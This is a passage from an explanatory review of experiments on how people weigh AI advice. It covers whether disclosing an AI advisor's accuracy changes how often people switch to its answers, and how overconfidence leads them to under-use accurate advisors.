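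Everyone who finished earned at least $4.25, with 75 cents for each transcript they guessed on, right or wrong, and 50 cents for a final questionnaire. A computer then picked one transcript at random, and participants earned another $3 if their final guess on it was right. Smaller bonuses, including one for stated confidence, could add another $2.

The confidence bonus rewarded honest answers. If c is the stated confidence as a fraction, the bonus was about 1 − (1 − c)² dollars for a right guess and 1 − c² dollars for a wrong one. For someone who thinks their guess is right with probability h, the expected bonus is

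1 − h(1 − c)² − (1 − h)c²,

which is highest when c = h. Someone who left the slider at its starting position of 50 got 75 cents whether or not the guess was right.

The final questionnaire measured expected AI accuracy by asking participants how many of the AI's five guesses they thought were right. The researchers put this question last because they worried that answering it earlier would influence participants' choices. They also ran smaller groups, totaling 181 people, who answered it just before seeing the AI's guesses and could win $1.50 for a correct answer.

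### Results in the six groups

The table gives each result as a percentage of all decisions, with five decisions per participant. The changes come from unrounded figures.

| AI accuracy | Participants | Right at first | Switch rate | Right at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, hidden | 91 | 30.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% | −4.6 points |
| 40%, hidden | 89 | 39.8% | 24.3% | 37.5% | −2.2 points |
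| 60%, hidden | 94 | 37.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% | +10.4 points |
| 20%, disclosed | 91 | 25.5% | 13.6% | 25.1% | −0.4 points |
| 40%, disclosed | 90 | 41.8% | 17.1% | 44.0% | +2.2 points |
| 60%, disclosed | 90 | 36.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% | +10.0 points |

The loss with the hidden 20 per cent advisor and both gains with the 60 per cent advisor are statistically significant, but the other three changes are not. People with the hidden 20 per cent advisor switched 98 times in 455 decisions and ended with 21 fewer right guesses than they started with. Those with the hidden 60 per cent advisor switched 117 times in 470 decisions and ended with 49 more.

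In their main table and text, Bhattacharya and colleagues report a gain of 0.44 points in accuracy for the disclosed 20 per cent group. But their accuracy figures show a loss of that size, from 116 correct guesses to 114, and an appendix table has the correct sign. Neither figure differs significantly from zero.

The next table compares the model's predictions with these results.

| Prediction | Result | Verdict |
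|---|---|---|
| Someone guessing at random is right a third of the time | First guesses were right 35.1% of the time | Arithmetic, so the data cannot test it |
| If accuracy is hidden, a better AI does not change switching | 22%, 24% and 25%, with no significant differences | Supported |
| If accuracy is hidden, a better AI never lowers final accuracy | 25%, 38% and 48% | Consistent, but the transcripts differed |
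| If accuracy is disclosed, a better AI never lowers switching | 14%, 17% and 23% | Supported |
| If accuracy is disclosed, a better AI never lowers final accuracy | 25%, 44% and 46% | Consistent, but the transcripts differed |
| Disclosure changes nothing if expected and true accuracy are both above, both below or both equal to p_i | With the 60% advisor, switching went from 25% to 23% and final accuracy from 48% to 46% | Consistent, but see below |
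| Disclosure never lowers switching or final accuracy if the AI is better than expected and at least as good as the person | No group met the conditions | Untested |
| Disclosure never raises switching or lowers final accuracy if the AI is worse than expected and no better than the person | Switching fell from 22% to 14% and from 24% to 17%; final accuracy was flat with the 20% advisor and rose with the 40% one | Right direction, but see below |

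The predictions about final accuracy are hard to judge because each advisor came with its own transcripts. Final accuracy was 12 points higher with the hidden 40 per cent advisor than with the hidden 20 per cent one, but first guesses had already been almost 10 points better. People lost accuracy by using either advisor, and the size of the loss did not differ significantly between the two. The result for the 60 per cent advisor is clearer because people gained ten points with it after starting slightly below the 40 per cent groups.

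The 20 per cent advisor lowered people's accuracy by 4.6 points when its own accuracy was hidden and by 0.4 points when it was disclosed, a significant difference. Disclosure seems to have prevented most of the loss, but part of the apparent protection may come from a difference in the groups' first guesses. The disclosed group's first guesses were worse, presumably by chance, and the two groups ended with almost the same accuracy. Switching every time would have lowered the disclosed group's accuracy by 5.5 points, compared with 10.1 points for the hidden group.

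The experiment also doesn't firmly establish that disclosure has a smaller effect on switching with the 60 per cent advisor than with the two less accurate ones. After adjusting for confidence and perceived difficulty, disclosure lowered switching by 8.7 percentage points with the 20 per cent advisor, 8.9 with the 40 per cent advisor and 1.8 with the 60 per cent advisor. Only the first two effects are significant. Each is about seven points larger than the third, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 12 per cent of the time.

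### How much people overrated their own guesses

Participants' average stated confidence was 62 per cent, but their first guesses were right only 35 per cent of the time. This 27-point gap is the clearest departure from the model, which assumes that people know how often they are right.

The overconfidence cost them money directly. Someone who is right 35 per cent of the time would earn an average confidence bonus of about 77 cents by stating 35 per cent, but only 70 cents by stating 62 per cent. Leaving the slider alone would earn them 75 cents.

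People's confidence also barely changed with their accuracy. They judged 28 per cent of the transcripts correctly in the 20 per cent advisor's set, 41 per cent in the 40 per cent advisor's and 37 per cent in the 60 per cent advisor's. Their average confidence was 64, 63 and 60 per cent. They did worse than chance on the first set but rated all three about equally difficult.

The slider may have contributed to the gap. It started at 50, well above the one-in-three chance of a random guess, so an indifferent participant who left it there would appear overconfident by 17 points. A cautious person would also tend to report a figure closer to 50, since the bonus at 50 doesn't depend on luck. Neither explanation accounts for an average above 50.

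Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Mistakes, Overconfidence, and the Effect of Sharing on Detecting Lies*, found similar overconfidence in their experiment with videos. Beating chance is hard even in simpler tasks. A meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, summarised in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview*, covered 24,483 judges and found an average accuracy of 54 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent.

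People can overrate themselves in this way without thinking they are better than others. In *Individual differences in self-reported lie detection abilities*, 63 per cent of participants rated their lie detection as better than chance, but only 20 per cent thought they were better at it than other people. Bhattacharya and colleagues' participants compared themselves with others a little more favourably. They ranked themselves by quarter, from 1 (top) to 4 (bottom), and chose 2.1 on average, whereas accurate answers would average about 2.5.

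### Was the 60 per cent advisor a tie?

People switched to the 60 per cent advisor about equally often with and without disclosure. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute this to p_i, p_e and p_a being about equal, so that disclosure gave people no reason to change their behaviour. The data fit this explanation if stated confidence stands for p_i. Confidence averaged 60 per cent in these groups, and people in the hidden group expected the AI to be right 58 per cent of the time, which does not differ significantly from its true accuracy.

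But a tie is consistent with any switch rate. The model would also have fit the results if nobody had switched without disclosure and everybody had switched with it. The equal switch rates are therefore not evidence for the tie.

The averages also don't show how many individuals faced a tie. The standard deviation was about 24 points for stated confidence and about 23 for expected AI accuracy. If one participant was 90 per cent sure of a guess and expected the AI to be 40 per cent accurate, and another had those figures reversed, each would have a clear preference, but their averages would be tied. Testing the explanation would require sorting individual decisions by each participant's own confidence and expected AI accuracy.

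The larger problem is using stated confidence as p_i. It can help predict what people will do, but not which choice would have had the highest payoff. Participants with this advisor were correct on their own about 37 per cent of the time. By that measure, the AI was 23 percentage points more accurate, and they should have taken its guess in every disagreement, with or without disclosure. Someone who did so would have got exactly three of the five transcripts right.

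The next table compares each group's final accuracy with the better of the two fixed policies.

| AI accuracy | Always stay | Always switch | Actual final accuracy | Shortfall from the better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, hidden | 30.1% | 20.0% | 25.5% | 4.6 points |
| 40%, hidden | 39.8% | 40.0% | 37.5% | 2.5 points |
| 60%, hidden | 37.4% | 60.0% | 47.9% | 12.1 points |
| 20%, disclosed | 25.5% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 0.4 points |
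| 40%, disclosed | 41.8% | 40.0% | 44.0% | None (2.2 points above) |
| 60%, disclosed | 36.2% | 60.0% | 46.2% | 13.8 points |

In the paper's title, "the good" is the gain from the advisor that was 60 per cent accurate, and "the ugly" is the loss from the one that was 20 per cent accurate when people weren't told its accuracy. Yet people gave up far more money with the better advisor. With a $3 prize, relying too little on it cost them 36 cents a question when its accuracy was hidden and 41 cents when it was disclosed, while relying too much on the 20 per cent advisor when its accuracy was hidden cost about 14 cents.

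This is partly because people could lose more with the better advisor. When the advisor's accuracy was hidden, the worst fixed policy would have lost 10.1 points with the 20 per cent advisor and 22.6 points with the 60 per cent advisor, and people lost roughly half of that in each case. Disclosing the accuracy made a difference only with the 20 per cent advisor. With the 60 per cent advisor, people still lost 58 per cent of what they could have lost.

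A similar gap appeared in a more recent experiment with a different task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles and told them that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time. The participants were right 37.0 per cent of the time on their own and 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer. The odds that they adopted a conflicting AI answer were about 42 per cent lower for each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale.

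Committing to an answer first may be part of the problem. In a second study by Cohen and colleagues, people saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The AI was right 60 per cent of the time, and people using it scored between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, depending on what else they saw. However, these puzzles were harder. People without help got only 24.6 per cent right, so participants had less reason to trust their own answers.

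Overconfidence probably also explains some of the shortfall. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju of 249 people, in which those who overestimated their competence tended to rely too little on AI advice.

### How often people switched when the guesses differed

The switch rates are shares of all decisions, including those where the person's guess matched the AI's and no switch was possible. A rate of 25 per cent therefore means that people switched in more than a quarter of the cases where the guesses differed. Bhattacharya and colleagues do not report how often the guesses differed, but one can estimate it.

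If the errors are independent and fall equally on the two impostors, the guesses match with probability

p_i · p_a + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_a)/2.

For the advisor with a hidden accuracy of 60 per cent, the chance that the two guesses agree is 0.374 × 0.6 + 0.626 × 0.4/2 = 0.35, so they differ in about 65 per cent of decisions. People switched in 24.9 per cent of decisions, which is about 38 per cent of the estimated disagreements. The table gives the corresponding estimate for each group. The last column is a rough estimate of how often people would have switched if they had compared the disclosed accuracy with their stated confidence. It assumes that confidence follows a bell curve and is no lower when the guesses differ.

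| AI accuracy | Estimated share of disagreements switched, hidden | Estimated share of disagreements switched, disclosed | Share the switching rule implies from stated confidence, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 21% | 4% |
| 40% | 37% | 26% | 20% |
| 60% | 38% | 35% | About 50% |

On these estimates, people responded to disclosure in the right direction but too weakly. Given their own confidence, they switched to the 20 per cent advisor too often and to the 60 per cent advisor too rarely. Overconfidence would then only partly explain why they under-used the better advisor, because even at their own level of confidence they should have switched to it more often.

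If people and the AI tended to choose the same impostors, they would disagree less often, and the true shares would be higher than those in the table. There is some reason to expect this, since participants also did worst on the transcripts that the AI mostly misjudged. For the 60 per cent advisor, the final scores put an upper limit on the share, however much the errors overlap. The hidden group would have made 57 more right guesses by always switching, so people must have rejected the AI's guess in at least 57 disagreements. They switched in 117, which is at most 67 per cent of their disagreements. The same calculation gives at most 62 per cent for the disclosed group. If the true share were near that limit, their switching could match their stated confidence.

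Some switches to the advisor with a disclosed accuracy of 20 per cent may also have been sensible. Participants knew that exactly one of its five guesses was right, and someone who had no idea about a particular transcript might reasonably suspect that the advisor was right about that one. The 91 people in this group switched 62 times in total and lost only two right guesses by doing so.

### Why disclosure reduced switching

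Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the fall in switching to the AI being less accurate than people expected. Across the three hidden groups, people expected the AI to be right 56 per cent of the time on average, so learning that it was right only 20 or 40 per cent of the time was disappointing. This explanation is plausible, but the model predicts a fall only if p_e was at least as high as p_i.

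That condition fails if p_i is measured by stated confidence. People in the hidden 20 per cent group were 65 per cent confident on average and expected the AI to be 54 per cent accurate. In the hidden 40 per cent group, the figures were 66 and 56 per cent. A person with either pair of beliefs would never switch, so disclosing a low accuracy would change nothing. If p_i is instead the actual hit rate in the 20 per cent group, which was 30 per cent, the average person should switch in every disagreement before disclosure and in none after it. The estimated switching rate fell from 33 per cent to 21 per cent.

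Differences between people could explain why neither calculation fits. If most participants trusted their own guesses more than the AI and a minority trusted the AI more, only the minority would switch, and disclosing the AI's accuracy would stop some of them. The paper's regressions support the idea that individuals weigh confidence in their own guess against the accuracy they expect from the AI. In the groups where the AI's accuracy was hidden, participants were about three percentage points less likely to switch when their confidence in a guess was ten points higher, and about two points more likely when they expected the AI to be ten points more accurate.

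The two sides of the comparison therefore carried roughly equal weight, as the model requires. Biswas and colleagues, by contrast, found in their delegation experiment that beliefs about the AI mattered more. But the weights are small, while under the switching rule a difference of ten points can take someone from never switching to always switching. Participants also reported their expectations after choosing, so those who had often switched may have raised their opinion of the AI to match their choices.

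### The effect of asking about the AI first

The smaller groups were meant to check for this problem. People who answered the question before choosing expected the AI to be right 63 per cent of the time on average, slightly but not significantly more than in the main groups. But asking first changed what people did with the 20 per cent advisor.

| 20 per cent advisor | Switch rate, asked last | Switch rate, asked first | Change in accuracy, asked last | Change in accuracy, asked first |
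|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 21.5% | 30.7% | −4.6 points | −4.7 points |
| Disclosed | 13.6% | 23.3% | −0.4 points | −6.7 points |

Both switch rates rose by more than nine points. Disclosure still lowered switching by about as much as before, but it no longer prevented the loss. Bhattacharya and colleagues had suspected that people might act in line with a belief they had just stated. Participants who had predicted that the AI would get three or four guesses right may have been slow to abandon it after learning that it got only one. Asking for the prediction first made no significant difference with the other two advisors.

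These groups had only 30 people each, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, the results weaken the paper's main argument for disclosure, which is that it protects people from a bad AI. In ordinary life, people often form an opinion of an AI before they see any figure for its accuracy, which is closer to the version of the experiment in which disclosure failed.

### What the design leaves untested

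The best AI advisor was right 60 per cent of the time, about what people expected, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether people use an AI more when they learn it is more accurate than they thought. The experiment also did not include an advisor that was right around 50 per cent of the time, for which disclosing the accuracy could have harmed these overconfident participants.

The results for each advisor also come from only five transcripts, so a single unusual game makes up a fifth of the evidence. Everyone with the 20 per cent advisor read the same five, so adding participants makes the averages for those transcripts more precise but doesn't show whether other transcripts would give the same results. Comparing hidden with disclosed accuracy is safer than comparing advisors, because participants in the hidden and disclosed groups read the same transcripts. Using many more sets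 of transcripts for each level of accuracy would have separated the effect of the AI from the difficulty of the games.

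## Experiments that tell people the AI's accuracy

The best advisor in the lie-detection experiment was right 60 per cent of the time, about as often as people expected. Other researchers have told participants that an AI was up to 95 per cent accurate, mostly on questions with two possible answers. Few laypeople are nearly that accurate, so almost everyone should take such an AI's answer whenever it differs from their own. People usually followed the AI more when they were told its accuracy was high, but they still kept many of their own answers.

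### Fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fakes. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid online workers wrote the fakes. The AI was a simple program that scored each review by the words in it. It correctly classified 87 per cent of the reviews that its developers had kept out of its training.

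Each group had 80 people, who judged 20 reviews each and earned 5 cents per review plus 2 cents for a right answer. They saw the AI's answer beside the review and, unlike the lie-detection participants, did not have to commit to their own answer first. The experiment therefore measured how often people agreed with the AI, not how often they switched to its answer.

| What people saw with the review | Right answers | Shortfall from always copying the AI |
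|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% | 35.9 points |
| The AI's answer | 61.9% | 25.1 points |
| The AI's answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% | 17.3 points |
| The AI's answer and its ten most important words, highlighted | 72.5% | 14.5 points |
| The AI's answer and its true accuracy, 87% | 74.6% | 12.4 points |

Unaided people did only slightly better than chance, so anyone who knew the AI's accuracy should have copied it every time. Telling people the AI's accuracy halved the gap between their score and what they would have scored by always copying it. We can estimate from the scores that people agreed with the AI on about 66 per cent of reviews when they weren't told its accuracy and about 80 per cent when they were. Someone who ignored the AI would have agreed with it on about half.

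Lai and Tan then gave other groups false accuracy figures of 70, 60 or 50 per cent, while the AI's answers stayed the same. People followed the AI a little less as the figure fell. But even people told it was right 50 per cent of the time followed it more, and scored significantly higher, than people who saw no figure.

Following an AI with a stated accuracy of 50 per cent is not a mistake in itself. People working alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, which is almost the same, and the model allows any amount of switching when the two accuracies are equal. But it is odd that people followed the AI more after learning its accuracy. A program that does no better than a coin toss gives no information about a review, so learning this should not make anyone follow it more unless they had expected it to be even worse.

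One possible reason is that people took any detail about the AI as a sign of quality. Lai and Tan found the same effect when they highlighted ten words at random. People agreed with the AI on 73.4 per cent of reviews with random highlighting, significantly more than when they saw only the AI's answer. They agreed on 78.7 per cent when the highlighted words were the ones that mattered.

The wording of the figure also mattered. Some people read that an accuracy of 50 per cent "means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times". They agreed with the AI about 10 per cent less than people who saw only the percentage, and no more than people who saw no figure. Their scores fell by about 7 per cent. They understood the figure better and so trusted the AI less, but the figure was false, and the AI was right 87 per cent of the time. Lai and Tan tried this wording only with the false figures of 50 and 60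 per cent, so it's unclear whether "about 9 out of 10" would make people follow an accurate AI more.

The benefit of telling people the AI's true accuracy may not be very robust. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), a follow-up on the same task, reports that guidelines and a statement of accuracy did not significantly raise people's trust in the AI's answers.

### Speed dates

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports a larger experiment in which people did answer first. The 1,994 participants read about two people who had met at a speed-dating event, including how one had rated the other, and predicted whether the rater wanted a second date. They then saw an AI's prediction and could change their own. Some saw no accuracy figure, and others read that the AI had been right 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent of the time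 on a large set of earlier dates.

All four accuracy figures were true, because Yin and colleagues had built a model with each accuracy. They chose 40 dates on which all four models gave the same answers, so any difference in how often people switched came from the figure they were told. On the first 20 dates, the AI was right 80 per cent of the time in every group.

Only 68 participants, or 3.4 per cent, did as well as that, so nearly everyone who read a figure of 90 or 95 per cent should have switched in every disagreement. At the lower figures, only some people should have switched. If the groups were of equal size, about 40 per cent of those who read "60 per cent" scored higher than 60 per cent themselves, but only about 11 per cent of those who read "70 per cent" scored above 70. Raising the figure from 60 to 70 per cent should therefore have led almost a third of people to switch instead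 of keeping their own answers.

Actual responses were much less sensitive to stated accuracy. People who read 90 or 95 per cent switched more than people who read 60 or 70 per cent or saw no figure, but there were few significant differences within either group. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in how often people switched. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) reports that, without a figure, people switched in about 30 per cent of disagreements and their final answers matched the AI's about 75 per cent of the time. With a stated accuracy of 90 or 95 per cent, the match rose only to about 80 per cent.

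After 20 dates, participants saw how many they had got right alone and how many the AI had got right. On the next 20, final answers agreed with the AI's significantly more often in every group, even among people who had read that the AI was 90 or 95 per cent accurate and had just seen it do worse. These people seem to have compared the AI's accuracy with their own, as the switching rule requires, and most had just learned that they were much less accurate. If they had compared it with the stated accuracy instead, they should have trusted the AI less.

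Every group received this feedback, so some of the increase could have come from practice or tiredness. But people who had scored below 55 per cent did not switch more after seeing an AI with a stated accuracy of 90 per cent get only 55 per cent right. Practice alone would probably have affected them too.

### Loan applications and visual puzzles

He et al., at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, suspected that people under-use accurate AI systems because they don't understand what an accuracy figure means. Their 281 participants decided whether to approve each of ten loan applications, then saw an AI's decision and could change their own. In a pilot with the same cases, 20 people without help were right 43 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. The AI was right on seven of the ten.

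One group saw only the AI's decisions. A second group also read that the AI was 75 per cent accurate. Each person in a third group read this too, and was told that the AI was about as reliable as one of three things: a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine's protection against covid or the punctuality of French trains.

Someone who always switched would have got 70 per cent right. The group without a figure got 54 per cent right and the group with the figure 55 per cent, and the two did not differ significantly in how often they switched. The group given the comparisons got 48 per cent right, significantly less than the others, though it did not switch significantly less often. Some people took the comparison as a warning. One wrote that weather forecasts were wrong most of the time, so it was ironic to use them as an example of 75 per cent accuracy. In a second experiment, 248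 people saw all three comparisons in turn, and none led to more use of the AI than the others.

In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, each participant worked with two AI systems, one after the other. One system was right 87.9 per cent of the time on a standard set of puzzles, and the other had solved 10 of 16, or 62.5 per cent. Participants scored 49.8 per cent, which looks like an even clearer case of under-reliance when compared with the stated AI accuracy of about 76 per cent, but that figure is a rough average for the two systems and not the accuracy of either.

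The experiment also concentrated on disagreements. A block of eight puzzles ended early once the participant's first answer had differed from the AI's four times. Cohen and colleagues analysed 206 such disagreements, and their percentages imply that the AI was right in 108 of them, or 52 per cent. Participants ended up right in about 103, or 50 per cent. The headline score of 49.8 per cent is so close to this that it probably comes from the same puzzles. If so, always switching would have raised their score by only two or three percentage points, and comparing their score with 76 per cent greatly exaggerates their loss.

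The next table compares the three experiments that report scores. The last column gives the share of the possible gain that people achieved, where 0 per cent means scoring no better than alone and 100 per cent means scoring as well as someone who always took the AI's answer.

| Experiment | Stated accuracy | Right alone | Always taking the AI's answer | Right with the AI and the figure | Share of possible gain |
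|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and Tan, reviews | 87% | 51.1% | 87% | 74.6% | 65% |
| He and colleagues, loans | 75% | 43% (pilot) | 70% | 55% | 44% |
| Cohen and colleagues, puzzles | 76% | 37.0% | About 52% | 49.8% | About 83% |

When participants weren't told the AI's accuracy, the share was 30 per cent for the reviews and 41 per cent for the loans. Disclosure therefore more than doubled the gain in one experiment and hardly changed it in the other. It also made little difference with the 60 per cent advisor in the lie-detection experiment. Cohen and colleagues told every group the AI's accuracy, so their high share can't be used to judge the effect of disclosure.

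### Adjusting a numerical estimate

Many experiments on advice ask for a number instead of a choice between answers. For example, people estimate the price of a house, see an advisor's estimate and give a final estimate. Researchers calculate the *weight of advice* by dividing the change in the person's estimate by the difference between the advisor's estimate and the person's first one. Someone who starts at $300,000, sees advice of $280,000 and settles on $290,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

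A weight of 0.5 is not comparable to switching half the time. Randomly switching on half of all disagreements gives an accuracy between the person's and the AI's, but averaging two numbers can beat both. Suppose the two estimates have independent errors that average zero, with variances v_i for the person and v_a for the advisor. If the person puts weight w on the advice, the variance of the final error is

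(1 − w)² · v_i + w² · v_a,

which is lowest when

w = v_i/(v_i + v_a).

If the person and the advisor are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5, and averaging halves the variance. Ignoring the advice or adopting it completely would forgo that improvement, whereas under the switching rule the choice between equally accurate answers doesn't matter. If the person's errors are typically three times as large as the advisor's, the best weight is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9.

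Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, studied how managers might treat accuracy figures. They asked 410 online workers to imagine owning a house and to estimate its value from photos and the prices of similar homes. Some had to decide whether to sell it, and others had to report its value on a business loan application. Participants then received advice from either an estate agent or an algorithm. Half read that 90 per cent of the advisor's estimates were within $5,000 of the sale price, and the rest saw no accuracy figure.

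| Purpose of the estimate | Weight on the algorithm, no figure | Weight on the algorithm, 90% figure |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to sell | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Reporting on a loan application | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The accuracy figure raised the weight on the algorithm's advice for people deciding whether to sell, but not for people filling in the application. It raised the weight on the estate agent's advice in both cases, from 0.58 to 0.79 for the application. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that people who may have to justify a number pay more attention to the 10 per cent error rate, and forgive errors less in an algorithm than in a person. That is possible, but the difference between the two purposes in the figure's effect on the algorithm was only marginally significant. People filling in the application also gave the algorithm a lot of weight without the figure.

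This experiment has no values for unaided accuracy or the AI's true accuracy. There was no real algorithm, and the advice was always 6 per cent below the participant's own first estimate. Participants earned one dollar regardless of their answers. If a participant first estimated $300,000, the advice was $282,000. If they believed the stated accuracy, there was a 90 per cent chance that the house would sell for between $277,000 and $287,000, so their own estimate was very probably at least $13,000 too high. Giving the advice a weight of 0.65 would move them to $288,300, still outside that range. Participants responded to the stated accuracy, but less than they should have if they believed it.

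*The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* compares advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two. People again made a judgement, received advice and could then revise their answer. They expected the combined systems to be the most accurate, but did not use advice from those systems more. Giving people accuracy figures increased their use of all three kinds of advisor, and they used the more accurate advisors more, whatever their type. For each kind of advisor, people who thought it more accurate used it more.

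This partly supports the idea that choices follow p_e when accuracy is hidden. Differences in belief predicted use when people judged the same kind of advisor, but higher expectations for combined systems did not lead to more use. A vague belief that humans and algorithms work better together may influence choices less than a number does. The increase for algorithms also fits only half of the house-price results, because people reporting a value to a lender did not respond.

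### When the figure does not fit the case

In the model, disclosure means telling people p_a, the AI's accuracy on the questions they face. Developers usually measure accuracy on a test set instead, and that figure can differ from p_a. Suppose an AI is right on 90 per cent of familiar cases and 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones, and its developers tested it only on familiar cases. Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time on both kinds is told the AI is 90 per cent accurate and always switches to its answer. Switching raises their accuracy by 20 percentage points if all their cases are familiar, but lowers it by 10 if all are unfamiliar.

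*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) argues against relying on stated accuracy because users often face data unlike the test set, and then they can't judge from the figure how far to trust the AI. The experiment did not test this directly, because none of the 234 participants saw an accuracy figure. Some of them first practised on eight fake-review cases, looking for flaws in the AI's answers and explanations and learning afterwards whether each answer was right. The researchers had chosen these cases so that the AI was right on only half of them, compared with 80 per cent in the main task.

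The practice was supposed to help people judge when to trust the AI, but it made them rely on the AI less. People who saw the AI's weaknesses early also underestimated how well it did. The eight cases had much the same effect as a misleading accuracy figure, because they were unrepresentative and people generalized from them to cases where the AI was much better.

In a second experiment, Yin and colleagues tested what happens when an AI's stated accuracy conflicts with the performance people see. They told 757 people that the AI was either 60 or 90 per cent accurate, then showed it getting either 55 or 100 per cent of the first 20 dates right. People told 90 per cent still switched to the AI's answer more than those told 60 per cent if they had seen a perfect score, but the stated accuracy made no significant difference if they had seen a score of 55 per cent.

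Dropping the figure was reasonable. An AI that is right 90 per cent of the time would get 11 or fewer out of 20 right less than once in 10,000 attempts, so the figure almost certainly did not describe these dates. A score of 16 out of 20 would be no reason to drop it, because the same AI would score 16 or lower about 13 per cent of the time. After such a score in the first experiment, people continued to give the figure some weight.

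In a third experiment, 1,042 people read that the AI's accuracy was either 50 or 90 per cent, then saw it score 55, 80 or 100 per cent on the first 20 dates. Everyone saw the same AI answers on the next 20. People switched more often when the early score was higher, whichever figure they had read. The stated figure still affected switching, even after a score of 55 per cent. People therefore combined the stated accuracy with the score they saw, though over only 20 cases a good AI could score badly by chance and put them off.

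### Why a true figure has a weak effect

Poor understanding of numbers explains some of the results but not the general tendency of people to stay with their own answer. It fits the extra trust people put in an AI with a stated accuracy of 50 per cent, and the loss of that extra trust when the accuracy was given as "5 out of 10". It also fits a pilot by Aghazadeh and colleagues, in which people gave about the same weight to advisors with stated accuracies of 90 and 99 per cent, although the second makes a tenth as many errors. But in the loan experiment, people who rated themselves as good with numbers did not use the AI significantly more or less than others. Of the 57 people who disliked the comparisons, 14 said that the percentage was clear enough without a comparison.

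He and colleagues concluded that people probably overrated their own skill at judging loans. They did not measure confidence, but someone who keeps their own answer when an AI with 75 per cent accuracy disagrees should think they have at least a 75 per cent chance of being right. The pilot participants were right 43 per cent of the time. Cohen and colleagues did measure confidence, and found that people adopted a conflicting AI answer 82 per cent of the time when they were least confident in their own and 36 per cent of the time when they were most confident. The best evidence for overconfidence is that Yin and colleagues' participants agreed with the AI more after seeing their own scores, even though some groups also got bad news about the AI.

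Overconfidence is a less convincing explanation for the hotel-review results. When Lai and Tan asked people at the end how many they had got right, about 42 per cent picked the correct range, 40 per cent guessed too low and 18 per cent too high. Most people had some help from the AI in reaching those scores, so their answers don't show how they rated their unaided judgement. Still, the answers suggest that people were not generally very confident, yet they missed 12 points they could have gained.

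Doubt about whether the figure applies can make staying rational. Suppose a person thinks there is a probability t that the stated accuracy s holds for their questions, and that otherwise the AI is no better than a coin toss. They should then expect an accuracy of

p_e = 0.5 + t · (s − 0.5).

The table shows how likely the figure must be to apply before the person should switch.

| Person's stated confidence | Stated accuracy 75% | Stated accuracy 90% |
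|---|---|---|
| 60% | t above 0.40 | t above 0.25 |
| 70% | t above 0.80 | t above 0.50 |

People who judge their own accuracy realistically would need strong doubts about the AI's stated accuracy to keep their own answer. Overconfident people would need only slight doubts if the stated accuracy is moderate. Someone who believes they are right 70 per cent of the time would reject an AI with a stated accuracy of 75 per cent if they thought there was a one-in-four chance that the figure didn't apply, but would still accept one with a stated accuracy of 90 per cent. This could explain why figures of 60 to 75 per cent made little difference to people judging loans and dates, while figures of 90 and 95 per cent did make a difference. None of the experiments asked people whether they believed the figure.

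People may also dislike giving up an answer they have already chosen. Telling people the AI's true accuracy helped most with the hotel reviews, where nobody had to commit to an answer first, and least with the loans, where everyone did. But the AI for the reviews was also more accurate, so people read a higher figure. Separating these causes would take an experiment that shows everyone the same true figure and randomly assigns who must answer first.

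Carelessness is a less likely cause. Yin and colleagues paid participants a flat $1.50 and offered some of them a bonus of 10 cents for each right answer, up to $4. The bonus made no significant difference to how often people switched.

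## Experiments that leave people to judge the AI's accuracy

People who have no figure for an AI's accuracy can still learn about it by watching its answers turn out right or wrong. Suppose someone expects an AI to be right 60 per cent of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had already seen ten of its answers, six right and four wrong. They then see five more, of which only one is right. Their tally is now 7 right answers out of 15, so they should expect an accuracy of 47 per cent. In general, someone whose belief p_e is as firm as n observations, and who then sees k right answers out of m, should move to

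(n · p_e + k)/(n + m).

This is Bayes' rule applied to an unknown proportion. If the person's initial belief carries the weight of only two observations, the same five answers should lower their estimate from 60 per cent to 31 per cent. If it carries the weight of 100 observations, the estimate should fall only to 58 per cent, so a small change of mind can be rational.

Now suppose that someone whose prior belief about the AI's accuracy carries the weight of ten observations revises it only half as far as they should. They end at 53 per cent instead of 47. If they are right 50 per cent of the time themselves, they continue switching to the AI's answer when the evidence should have led them to keep their own. If the AI is right 20 per cent of the time, switching lowers their accuracy by 30 percentage points, which costs them an average of 90 cents a question with a $3 prize. If the AI keeps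 getting one answer in five right, someone who follows Bayes' rule will put its accuracy below 50 per cent after about four answers, but the slow learner needs more than ten.

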